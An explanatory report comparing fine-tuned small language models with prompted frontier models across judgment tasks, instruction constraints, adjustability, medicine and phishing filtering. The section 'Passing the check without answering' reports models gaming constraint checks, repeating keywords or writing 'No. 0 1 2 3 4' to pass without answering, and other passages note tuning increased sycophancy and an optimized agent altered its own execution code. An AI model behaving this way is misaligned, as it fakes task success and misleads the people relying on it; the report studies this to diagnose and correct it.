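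A model trained on management should get less help from topic when it is tested on other fields. In that test, the tuned GPT-4.1 averaged 37.9%, and three smaller tuned models averaged 32% to 33%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 34% without tuning, so the small models no longer had an advantage over it. On the original task, the 4-billion-parameter model did as well as any other, and the larger model's extra capacity helped only when the format or field changed. Anyone choosing a size for a tuned model should therefore test it on inputs that differ from its training data.

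A tuned model also preserves the standards of its time. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7%, against 58.3% for one trained on recent articles, partly because it called too many ideas exceptional. (It also had about a quarter fewer examples.)

### Letting a model write the rule

Gong and colleagues conclude that tacit standards are lost when turned into instructions. Less may be lost if someone other than the expert writes the instructions. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o real tutoring conversations about children's math mistakes, with responses from both novices and experts, and asked it to describe how the experts decide what to say. They compared its description with a three-step guide that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing expert tutors.

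GPT-4o wrote better tutoring responses when given its own description than when given the experts' guide. Human novices who read the description also came closer to the experts' level than novices who read the guide. GPT-4o was also the main judge of the responses, which may have biased the ratings toward its own advice, though the researchers compared them with experienced tutors' ratings. The improvement came mainly from how the responses were phrased.

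A standard that experts can't explain may still fit in a prompt if a model can infer it from their decisions. Bridgewater's failed attempt at automatic prompt optimization suggests that this doesn't always work. Still, before paying for tuning, the shop could give a frontier model a few hundred of the manager's decisions and ask it to write the policy, which would cost little.

### Matching a committee and being right

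The Bridgewater and Tsinghua studies both measure accuracy by agreement with past decisions, which can reward a model for copying bias. If an admissions committee marks down applicants with foreign names, a model that reproduces its decisions perfectly scores 100%, while a fairer model that decides the same way but ignores names scores lower.

For yes-or-no decisions, a model's true accuracy is

$$a = c + d(2w - 1)$$

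where $c$ is the committee's accuracy, $d$ is the share of cases in which the model disagrees with the committee, and $w$ is the share of those disagreements in which the committee is wrong. A perfect copy has $d = 0$, so it is exactly as accurate as the committee. A model that sometimes disagrees is more accurate than the committee if $w$ is above one half. Comparing the model with the committee's records reveals $d$ but not $w$.

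Something close to this happened at St George's Hospital Medical School in London. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, a program completed there in 1979 agreed with the selection panel 90 to 95% of the time, and by 1982 it was screening every initial application. Britain's Commission for Racial Equality later found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. An editorial reproduced by the AI Incident Database says that as many as 60 of 2,000 applicants a year (3%) may have been refused an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. A program that interviewed those 60 and otherwise copied the panel would have agreed with it 97% of the time. The real program agreed less often than that, so its agreement rate could not have shown whether it discriminated, and someone had to check which applicants it turned down.

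The same reasoning applies to the management experts' 41.6%, which measures how well they guessed an article's journal from a short pitch. An expert may correctly judge an idea to be strong but guess wrong because the study was weak and ended up in a minor journal. The experts also agreed with one another barely more than chance would predict, so there was no clear expert standard for the model to surpass. Gong and colleagues call the tiers a proxy and warn that models trained on them may inherit journals' known bias toward incremental work.

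Other proxies have similar problems. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) pairs articles from the same field and year and treats the more cited one as better. Gong and colleagues object that citations partly reflect the prestige of the journal, but they checked their own tiers against citation measures in seven of their eight fields.

In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) compared models' choices with the future work proposed in 19 machine-learning papers, without assuming that the experts were correct. They separated steady disagreement from unstable choices, which would be useful for the shop too. If a tuned model firmly and repeatedly disagrees with the manager about some kind of complaint, a second person should look at those cases, because the manager may be wrong.

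Bridgewater may only need a reading filter to match its investors' judgments, since they will read what it selects. The published results do not address whether the filter helps them invest better.

### One person's preferences

A single person leaves far fewer decisions to learn from than a profession does. The strongest test of tuning to individuals is *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tuned Llama 3.1 8B in two ways, using ratings that 1,500 people gave to models' answers in 2023. One version learned from everyone's pooled ratings. The other also learned a code for each person, equivalent to ten tokens, which it received with that person's prompts.

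Two years later, 530 of the same people, from 52 countries, chatted with four models without knowing which was which. The models were the two tuned versions, the original Llama, and a Llama with 8 or 70 billion parameters whose prompt gave the user's demographics and, for some participants, a summary of their preferences written by GPT-4o. After one response from each model, participants preferred the individually tuned version in 31.8% of trials, the pooled version in 28.5%, the original in 22.0% and the prompted model in 17.7%. All four had already been through Meta's instruction training, so the main weakness of the InstructGPT comparison does not apply here, but even the 70-billion-parameter Llama is much less capable than a frontier model.

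Most of the benefit came from the pooled ratings. On a 100-point scale, people rated the pooled version 4.3 points above the original, and tailoring to the individual added only 1.5. Length explains part of the result. The tuned models' first responses averaged 355 characters, compared with 262 for the prompted model, and each extra 100 characters raised the odds of being chosen by 57%. When length was controlled for, the individually tuned model still beat the original, but most of the prompted model's disadvantage disappeared. Describing the user may have hurt mainly because it shortened the answers. Tuning also made the models more sycophantic, which participants rewarded.

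Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o simulating the participants. It ranked the models correctly overall but identified a given person's favorite only 32% of the time, while random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Studies of personal tuning that rely on simulated users therefore deserve less weight.

Individual data also added little in a study of scientists. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, asked seven quantum-computing researchers to choose between research proposals. With 15 of a researcher's choices in its prompt, GPT-5.5 scored 0.48 at predicting that researcher's other choices, while a consistent coin flip would score about 0.5. A system that rated proposals on six criteria, such as novelty, and learned how to weigh them for each researcher scored 0.69. It had already scored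 0.68 with weights for researchers in general, a difference of roughly one pair in a test of 70. The system left GPT-5.5's own parameters unchanged, so learning from people's choices does not always require fine-tuning the language model.

Some individual differences are real. Two of the researchers made opposite choices about the same pairs, so no shared model can match both. But fifteen choices may be too few to learn these differences from. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) cites earlier findings that the benefit of personal tuning grows with the length of a user's history. It describes a two-stage method that uses limited data well, in which a model first learns the task from many users and a small add-on then learns from one user's records. The shop could likewise train one model on all its managers' decisions and add a personal layer only for managers with a long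 record.

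## Controllability: meeting constraints and staying adjustable

A model that has learned an organization's standards may be hard to adjust when those standards change. Suppose a clinic tunes a small model on 3,000 of its letters to patients, all of which are under 200 words, open with the appointment time and, for privacy, leave out the diagnosis. The tuned model follows these rules almost every time, however the receptionist words the request. Then the clinic decides that, starting the next day, letters must name the diagnosis. With a prompted model, the clinic could edit one sentence of the prompt. The tuned model may keep leaving the diagnosis out because every letter it trained on did so, and the clinic has no letters of the new kind to retrain it on.

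Three properties of controllability matter here. Constraint satisfaction is how often the output meets stated requirements, such as a length limit, a format or a ban on certain content. Consistency is how little the results vary when people word the same request differently. Adjustability is how reliably the model's behavior changes when its operator changes the instructions. For the clinic, tuning improved constraint satisfaction and consistency but harmed adjustability.

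### Measuring and training constraint following

OpenAI's labelers judged whether InstructGPT had met explicit constraints. IFEval, a 2023 benchmark, checks constraints with short programs. It has 541 prompts with 25 kinds of constraint, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on capital letters. A model's score is the percentage of prompts it passes. By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters were scoring above 80%. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that most models had overfitted to those 25 kinds. Their benchmark, IFBench, has 58 new ones, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it.

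Pyatkin and colleagues also used such programs to train models with reinforcement learning on other constraints. The table shows the effect on Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to judge the general quality of answers.

| Tülu 3, 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before constraint training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Rewarded for constraints only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
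| Rewarded for constraints and general quality | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The tuned models with 7 and 8 billion parameters beat most of the leading models of the time on IFBench, though not OpenAI's o3. But the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that scored 53.7 on IFBench scored only 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2, because its constraint training started directly from the base model.

The small models' lead did not last. Grok 4.3 tops Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, a public ranking, with 83.3%. Developers of general-purpose models now also train them on checkable constraints. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a gain of 24.7% on IFBench from reinforcement learning on a model that already followed instructions. As with InstructGPT, the small models had won partly because their rivals lacked a kind of training that later became common.

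Constraint training seems to work mainly by removing habits that break constraints. *SciIF* (2026) examines 48 IFEval prompts on which an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model passed only after such training. Most of the improvement was on constraints that forbid extra text or require exact wording, and the tuned model wrote fewer preambles. The untuned model had the knowledge it needed, so the training elicited an ability it already had, and a prompt such as "write only the letter" might achieve some of the same improvement.

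### Passing the check without answering

Counting the words in a response doesn't measure whether it answers the question. Pyatkin and colleagues asked one of their tuned models for the most profitable discount at a flower shop, in at least 972 words and with certain keywords. The model repeated the keywords over and over and never attempted the problem.

Large models also meet constraints at the expense of answer quality. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) had three language models rate answers to IFBench prompts out of 10. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 on one request, but when the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it wrote "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the constraint check but scored 2. Among frontier models, those with the highest constraint scores tended to give the worst answers. Artificial Analysis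 ranks models by constraint scores alone, so Grok's 83.3% doesn't show how useful its answers were.

Yoon and colleagues then trained small models on checkable constraints in five setups, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The average constraint score rose from 27.0 to 44.9 while answer quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0. They explain the fall with Bayes' rule. For a request $x$, constraints $c$ and response $y$,

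$$\log p(y\mid x,c) = \log p(c\mid y,x) + \log p(y\mid x) - \log p(c\mid x)$$

The first term on the right is high when the response meets the constraints, and the second is high when the response is a likely one for the request. The third does not depend on the response. A checking program rewards only the first term, so training on that reward can lower the second.

Simply adding the second term to the reward made the models repeat predictable phrases, so Yoon and colleagues set lower and upper limits on a response's likelihood. They took the limits from two responses the model wrote before training, one with the constraints and one without, by measuring how likely each was as a response to the request alone. A new response earns a bonus if its likelihood falls between the limits, and no reward at all if it exceeds the upper one. With this method, quality held at 4.6 and the constraint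 score rose to 34.6, a gain less than half as large as the original one.

Better tests may also help. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) has models write a document from an outline, with constraints on particular sections and separate requirements for the content. Training on similar tasks led to much less of this behavior. The clinic should likewise check both the word count of its letters and whether they tell patients what they need to know.

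### How far a prompt can go

Before constraint training became common, researchers developed methods that control a model while it writes. Typically, a second program estimates how likely the text so far is to meet the constraint and adjusts the probabilities of the next tokens accordingly. *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era* (Ashok and Póczos, 2024) compared several of these methods with plain prompting on instruction-tuned models of about 7 billion parameters. Prompting did better on most tasks. On the task of avoiding toxic text, human raters gave a prompted Mistral model 7.86 out of 10, the best of the other methods on the same model 7.48, and a human writer 7.92.

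Counting was much harder. In one set of tests, the prompted model wrote exactly ten words 14% of the time and never used exactly two verbs. A method called NeuroLogic did better than prompting at producing two or three sentences.

These results favor prompting over control during writing, but Ashok and Póczos did not test a model tuned to meet constraints, as Pyatkin and colleagues later did. Before that training, Tülu 3 was weakest on IFBench's word and sentence constraints. Its score rose from 7% to 48% on word constraints and from 13% to 37% on sentence constraints. Its score on counting constraints rose much less, from 45% to 53%.

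A missing length limit can also make a large model look worse than it is. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) tested 31 models of 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 benchmark problems. On 115 of these, small models did better on average than large ones. Hakim then told three small and four larger models to keep their answers short, such as under 50 words for mathematics. On the same 115 problems, the larger models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' fell by 3 points.

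The small models were still ahead by almost 15 points overall. The larger models regained their lead on two of the five benchmarks, one of school mathematics and one of science, which together supplied only 24 of the 115 problems. On a reading test, brevity did not narrow the gap. Hakim calls the overall effect an upper bound, because he chose the larger models partly for their tendency to overexplain. The choice of problems probably exaggerates the effect further, because a model that does unusually badly on certain problems with one prompt will tend to do better on them with almost any other. But a length limit is easy to try, and a comparison without one may underestimate the large model.

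### Consistency across rewordings

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds nine variants of each IFEval prompt. Some reword the request, others add a harmless extra instruction, and others change a detail such as the number of words. A model gets credit only if it passes on the original prompt and all nine variants. GPT-5's score fell from 95.9% to 78.4%, and the score of the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, fell from 58.0% to 22.2%.

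Part of this drop comes from the strictness of the test. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each version independently, it would pass all ten only $0.959^{10} \approx 66\%$ of the time. Its actual score is higher because its failures cluster on certain prompts. Generating several answers and rejecting the bad ones helped a great deal, making a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model more reliable than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

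Tuning on a single task can also make a small model more consistent when instructions are reworded, even if the training instruction never varies. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, tuned Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, then measured the standard deviation of their performance across paraphrased instructions. Tuning cut it by 54 to 71% in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. It made no clear difference at 8 billion, but the larger models already varied less before tuning. *RoParQ* (2025) similarly reports that a model tuned for consistency matched much larger ones on paraphrased questions.

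A better prompt can remove some of this variation too. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) attributes much of it to prompts that do not state the task clearly. Explicit instructions reduced the variation, and worked examples reduced it most. The clinic could also avoid the problem by giving its receptionists a form to fill in, so that the model always gets the same wording.

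### When the rules change

The clearest evidence that tuning makes models less adjustable comes from *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026), which tuned models to always choose the same side in everyday dilemmas. Each dilemma had two reasonable answers, such as one that favors the individual and one that favors the group. Before tuning, the models could take either side when explicitly instructed. As training went on, they increasingly chose the trained side whatever the prompt said, even on topics absent from the training data. This happened with supervised training, RLHF and DPO (a related method), and the loss of adjustability was greater when the penalty for drifting from the original model was weaker.

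When Dierking and colleagues asked the tuned models which answer expressed a given view, the models often could not tell, so they mostly weren't refusing to adjust. Training them only to recognize the views restored much of the lost adjustability and left most of their default behavior in place. When the models answered in their own words instead of choosing between options, they lost adjustability later in training, so a model that writes letters may stay adjustable longer than a classifier.

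Another approach is to put the rules in the prompt during training and vary them. *SingGuard* (2026), which describes a safety-screening model, warns that a tuned model may not apply a new policy added to its prompt. The model's developers therefore trained it on many versions of the policy, with some rules removed, reworded or given new exceptions, and changed the correct answers to match. The clinic could likewise train on letters written under several sets of rules. Beam's developers trained for changes in the middle of a conversation, using simulated users who introduce or revise instructions.

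*BabelSafe* (2026) tests a 7-billion-parameter model that reads its rules each time it runs. The developers trained it on both its original rules and rules added later, and it did equally well on both, with an F1 of 0.97 for each on one set of queries. This shows that the update did not harm performance on the old rules, but it does not show that the model can apply a rule it has never seen.

Some companies prefer to train long policies into a model's weights, because processing them with every query takes a lot of compute and small models follow them poorly when prompted. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents*, tested models on policies that require up to six decisions in a row about an image. With a text-only policy in the prompt, a 7-billion-parameter model was right 13% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 90% of the time. Training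 the policy into the small model raised its accuracy by as much as 79 points, to about Claude's level.

A model fine-tuned to follow a policy may respond oddly if that policy later appears in its prompt. *When Context Returns* (2026) finds that putting the original instructions back in the prompt after training can make a model less accurate, even though they contain nothing new. An operator who wants to override one old rule should therefore test the model with the new prompt first.

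Prompted models don't always adapt either. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested whether general-purpose models could judge the safety of prompts under changed definitions of safety. The models often kept applying their prior notion of safety, but they adapted more than twice as well when the labels were "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe". A prompted model is easier to adjust when the new rule does not conflict with something it learned in training.

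### Losing the habit of following instructions

Narrow tuning can also weaken general instruction following. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, tuned three models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters on 9,600 questions and short answers from either biomedical articles or technical documents. The biomedical training raised SmolLM3-3B's accuracy on the new questions by 21 points but lowered its IFEval score from 71% to 9%. Across all the models and subjects, IFEval scores fell by an average of 45 points.

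Fine-tuning shortened the models' typical IFEval answer from 190 words to 20. When asked for an all-lowercase letter urging a friend to vote, the tuned SmolLM3 wrote only "Please go and vote in the upcoming election." Scores barely changed on a multiple-choice knowledge test that required no writing, so the models still had their knowledge but responded differently.

Shi and colleagues prevented most of this damage by having each original model answer 9,600 general instructions before tuning. They then minimized

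$$L = L_D + \lambda L_R$$

where $L_D$ is the error on the new facts and $L_R$ measures how far the tuned model's token probabilities have moved from the original's on those saved answers. They set the weight $\lambda$ at 0.25. The average loss on five general benchmarks fell from 28.1 points to 2.4, and the models learned as many new facts as before. In a simpler version of the method, answers from a public dataset protected the models less well than their own answers did. LoRA alone cut the loss to 13.7 points, but the models then learned only a third as much.

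The damage varies widely. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026), the IFEval score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model did not fall after tuning on 42,000 classification examples with one-token answers, so short training answers are not always harmful. In *Towards Better Understanding Table Instruction Tuning* (2025), tuning on questions about tables lowered the IFEval scores of Mistral models by more than 20 points but raised those of Phi models.

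Mixing general examples into the training data helps only if they cover the ability at risk. In *Can Large Language Models Master Complex Card Games?* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter Llama tuned on card games lost 11 points on a mathematics test and almost nothing on IFEval, a test of instruction following. Further training on general data, which included no instruction-following examples, restored its mathematics score, but its IFEval score fell from 74.3 to 69.0.

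Separate LoRA add-ons also limit the damage, since the clinic can load one for its letters and use the original model for everything else. Removing an add-on restores the original behavior, including any safety training that the tuning had weakened. But the letter add-on is active when the clinic writes letters, which is when the new rule about diagnoses has to be followed. The clinic should test the add-on with changed instructions before relying on it, and keep a prompted model ready in case the rules change faster than it can retrain.

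## When prompting the larger model wins

One reason for the clinic to keep a prompted model is that rules change. Another is that some of its work may be too varied for any set of training examples to cover. Writing an appointment letter takes one skill, but explaining an unusual scan takes medical knowledge, an accurate reading of the scan and judgment about how much it proves.

### Broad knowledge and mixed skills

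*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 laboratory questions in chemistry, biology and materials science. In a typical question, the model gets a spectrum, a microscope image or a table of measurements and has to work out what the evidence supports. The 24 general-purpose models averaged 37.3%, compared with 25.0% for the four specialized for science. The best general-purpose model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9%, against 29.0% for the best specialist.

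These averages do not show that specialization did harm. The general group includes some of the strongest models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, while the specialists all belong to the Intern series. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the groups also differ in scale, training and inference settings. A fairer test would compare each specialist with the general model its developers started from. The best specialist is itself large, with 397 billion parameters. Still, a laboratory choosing among these 28 models would do better with a leading general one.

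The models' errors suggest why specialist training helps so little here. For the typical model, about a third of the errors came from misreading fine detail in an image, such as an exact value on a curve, and about a fifth from trusting familiar scientific patterns over the evidence in the picture. More chemistry text would not fix the first problem and might worsen the second. If a question takes three steps that succeed independently, the chance of a right answer is

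$$P = p_{\text{read}} \times p_{\text{know}} \times p_{\text{reason}}$$

Suppose a model reads the image correctly 60% of the time, knows the relevant chemistry 80% of the time and reasons correctly 70% of the time. It gets 34% of the questions right. Tuning that raises its chemistry to 95% raises its score to only 40%. If the tuning also lowers its image reading to 50%, the score falls to 33%. A general model that is somewhat better at all three steps, at 70%, 85% and 80%, gets 48%.

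### General models against clinical tools

Medicine offers some of the most direct tests of specialized products against general models, and the results conflict. OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are tools that answer doctors' clinical questions. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared both with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1,000 test items, and the general models won. *Nature Medicine* later published a version with newer general models, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

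eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives the scores from the published version. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, Gemini scored 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. On HealthBench, which consists of realistic health conversations, GPT scored 88.0% and the two clinical tools scored about 62%.

OpenEvidence called for a retraction. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), a news article in the journal JMIR, reports that the company alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest and flawed methods. Peer reviewers had raised a different concern, that general models may have trained on the answers to these public questions. One reviewer found fundamental flaws in the first version but said its basic observation might be right (*Peer Review File*, 2026).

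Physicians reached the opposite conclusion in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026). The 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 real questions from doctors, without knowing which system wrote each answer. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 24.7 points higher than its loss rate. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5's win rate was 21.1 points lower than its loss rate.

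The questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, the company sent out the surveys, and about half of the physicians had accounts with it. OpenEvidence still led among physicians without accounts, but by a smaller margin. It also led by 14 points on a sample of questions from HealthBench, the benchmark on which it had trailed all three general models in the *Nature Medicine* study. In that study, a panel of AI models scored the answers, but AI judging can't fully explain the reversal. When Feng and colleagues had AI models compare the answers in pairs, as the physicians had, they generally agreed that OpenEvidence was best. Differences in the scoring method and in the versions tested probably matter too.

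Human judges sometimes prefer a general model to a specialized one. In *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, a blinded study at several medical centers, ChatGPT-5 Thinking received higher ratings than OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed, a certified medical device. A hospital choosing a system would learn more from having its own doctors rate answers to its own questions than from any of these rankings.

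The clinical tools also combine a language model with medical sources and other software, so it is hard to tell from their results what effect tuning alone has. The extra software isn't always worth the added computation. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which clinical agents were modestly more accurate than plain language models but used more than ten times as many tokens.

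### What medical tuning adds

Comparing a model with a medically tuned version of itself isolates the effect of tuning much better. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compares Llama 3.1 8B with UltraMedical, a version that other researchers had tuned on medical text. When asked to pick the right definition of a medical term from five options, Llama scored 76.1% and UltraMedical 74.1%, a gap small enough to be chance. When asked to decide whether a word in a patient's record was jargon, Llama scored 58.8% and UltraMedical 53.1%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

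UltraMedical got 368 of the jargon questions wrong that Llama got right, and in 367 of them it labeled an ordinary word as jargon. It was also overconfident. Keng and Sun found that the two models relied on largely the same internal components, but UltraMedical gave more weight to a few that favored the answer "jargon." Reducing that weight closed the gap. The tuning seems to have made the model more likely to answer "jargon" without adding knowledge that helped on these tests.

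Earlier models gained more from medical training. *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024) reports that medical models consistently beat general Llama 2 models of the same size on tests of clinical reasoning. Newer general models have probably absorbed more medicine in pretraining, which leaves less for tuning to add. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) notes that there is still no conclusive evidence that medical models have a consistent advantage in everyday practice.

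Supplying documents can help more than medical tuning does. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) asked models to write the conclusions of 81 meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. It compared the general 27-billion-parameter model Gemma with its medical version, MedGemma. Three AI judges scored the conclusions out of 5.

| What the model received | Gemma | MedGemma | MedGemma's lead |
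|---|---|---|---|
| Title only | 1.77 | 2.17 | 0.40 |
| Title and abstracts of the pooled studies | 2.58 | 2.72 | 0.14 |

The abstracts raised Gemma's score by 0.81, twice as much as medical tuning did, and removed about two thirds of MedGemma's lead. The remaining lead was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.054). With the abstracts, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model without medical tuning also scored 2.72.

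This approach depends on accurate documents. When Ha and colleagues reversed the factual claims in the abstracts, every model wrote the false claims into its conclusion, including MedGemma despite its medical training, and scores fell to about 1.

### Why facts are harder to add than habits

Fine-tuning is better at changing a model's behavior than at adding facts. All 3,000 of the clinic's letters teach the same length limit, but a child's dose of a particular drug may appear in only one, and the model would need many passes over that letter to learn the dose. As with the trivia questions, learning one fact does not help with another. If the model makes those passes over the clinic's letters alone, it will start to memorize their wording, get worse at new letters and lose some of its general knowledge.

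Pretraining carries less of this risk. A specialized dataset can make up a few percent of the pretraining text, and the general text around it makes memorization less likely, so developers can repeat the specialized part dozens of times. Including the data in pretraining, rather than only in fine-tuning, can improve a model's performance in the field and reduce forgetting. The benefit tends to be largest for material unlike ordinary web pages, such as musical notation.

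Hospital notes are another example of such material. In *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023), specialized clinical models with only 345 million parameters substantially outperformed every in-context learning method tested. Their developers pretrained them on clinical notes, then fine-tuned them on labeled examples. But few clinics can afford to pretrain a model. When a task depends on facts, they will usually do better to put the right documents in the prompt or use a larger model whose training already covered the field.

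### When the inputs change

A tuned model can also fail on out-of-distribution inputs, which differ in kind from its training data. Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026) studied this with spam and phishing in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They tuned two versions of each of three models, one on early-2000s emails from the energy company Enron and the other on a mixture of the Enron emails, a more varied public collection and phishing emails from around 2020. The table gives F1 scores on held-out emails from the same source as the training data.

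| Model | Enron: untuned | Enron: tuned | Mixture: untuned | Mixture: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Mistral 12B | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

Varied training data helped Gemma greatly but Llama only a little, so collecting more kinds of email might not fix the failure. The published tables omit the Enron-only models' scores on the other two collections, which would have measured the failure directly. Bobe and colleagues also did not test a prompted frontier model.

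Their best evidence of fragility comes from an analysis of which words influenced the model's decisions. Even Gemma's best version had learned to treat a formal, professional style as a sign that an email was legitimate, so it let through a promotional newsletter about computer security. A phishing email in the same style might get through too. Bad labels may have contributed. When the researchers used this model to check the data, its confident predictions contradicted 17% of the Enron labels and 22% of those in the recent phishing collection, though people reviewed only some of these conflicts.

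UltraMedical had a similar drop, measured at 5.7 points, on jargon, a task its medical tuning had not covered. It had apparently learned to associate clinical text with specialized language, just as Gemma associated business language with honesty. In the Tsinghua study of research ideas, the small tuned models also lost their entire lead over Gemini when the ideas came from other fields.

How much such failures matter depends on how often unfamiliar inputs turn up. If a specialist leads the large model by $g$ points on familiar inputs and trails it by $d$ points on unfamiliar ones, the large model is more accurate overall once the share of unfamiliar inputs exceeds

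$$s^* = \frac{g}{g+d}$$

With a lead of 5 points and a deficit of 30, the limit is about 14% of inputs. A clinic can estimate its actual share from past records. A company filtering phishing emails can't rely on past records in the same way, because attackers choose what to send and will favor whatever gets through.

### Better prompts for the larger model

Small tuned models have often beaten large ones given only a short, untested prompt. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) argues that comparing models with unoptimized prompts can be misleading. Writing a better prompt by hand takes time, but software can automate much of it.

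*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical procedure for improving a prompt with 100 to 300 labeled examples. A program runs a first prompt on half of the examples and collects the wrong answers. It gives the prompt and these failures to a language model, which writes several revised prompts. The program then scores the revisions on the other half of the examples, keeps the best one and repeats for up to three rounds. A separate test set measures the final prompt's performance, because its score on the examples used to choose it will be too high.

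*GEPA* (2025) introduced a more elaborate optimizer. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) explains that GEPA considers any prompt with the best score so far on at least one task, drops redundant ones and picks the next prompt to revise from the rest. This helps it avoid the dead ends that can come from always revising the prompt with the best average score. For the shop, GEPA could keep a prompt that handles refunds unusually well but has a mediocre average score, and that prompt could contribute to a later version.

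The GEPA paper compares its optimizer with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores a model's attempts at the same prompt relative to one another. Both methods started from Qwen3 8B, and GRPO used 24,000 attempts. GEPA outperformed GRPO by 6% on average across six tasks, and by up to 20%, with up to 35 times fewer attempts. GEPA probably needs fewer because it learns from written comments that can explain what went wrong, while GRPO learns only from scores.

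Both methods used the same 8-billion-parameter model, so the result shows that a good prompt can beat fine-tuning but doesn't compare large models with small ones. It still weakens the case for fine-tuning a small model, because prompt optimization also works on large commercial models whose weights customers can't change.

Later research casts doubt on how reliable these gains are. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) reports that prompt optimizers often perform inconsistently across tasks and models. Revisions that improve results on one benchmark frequently fail to help on another, and an optimizer that does well on logical reasoning may make results in mathematics substantially worse. At Bridgewater, automatic optimization brought no improvement over the investors' own instructions. Some gains may not come from the prompt's wording. When *Beneath the Surface*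 applied GEPA to software agents, one of the winning versions had also changed the code that runs the agent's commands.

The same prompt can expose different weaknesses in different models, so a prompt optimized for one model may not suit its replacement. *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, 2026) adapted the instructions to each model on a banking benchmark and, in one configuration, sent difficult situations to a larger model. The 7% figure excludes developers' time, and the method requires a way to tell successful runs from failed ones. If developers have one, a cheap model with a carefully fitted prompt is a third option besides tuning a small model and paying for a large one.

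A shop with 300 labeled complaints should therefore optimize a prompt before fine-tuning a model. If the prompt falls short, the shop can still use the labels for fine-tuning.

### How long a specialist's lead lasts

A specialized model's win over general models can become outdated when those general models do. *GastroGPT* describes a model customized for gastroenterology that averaged 8.1 out of 10 from expert raters, while Claude averaged 7.0, Bard 5.7 and GPT-4 5.2. Those general models are now far behind the frontier, so the result is little help to a hospital today. General models overtook specialized ones on medical exams as early as 2023, when Microsoft's *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* reported that GPT-4, with an elaborate prompting method called Medprompt, had beaten Google's Med-PaLM 2. GPT-4 with Medprompt scored 90.2% on MedQA, according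 to *From Medprompt to o1* (2024).

General models led in both versions of the study by Vishwanath and colleagues, which tested successive generations, but specialists improve too. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reports that OpenEvidence's Darwin model reached 100% on MedQA in September 2026, up from the 89.6% in the *Nature Medicine* study. Preply's grammar model gives an idea of how quickly an unchanged specialist's lead can shrink. It beat GPT-5.4 by 19 points and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol by 9.

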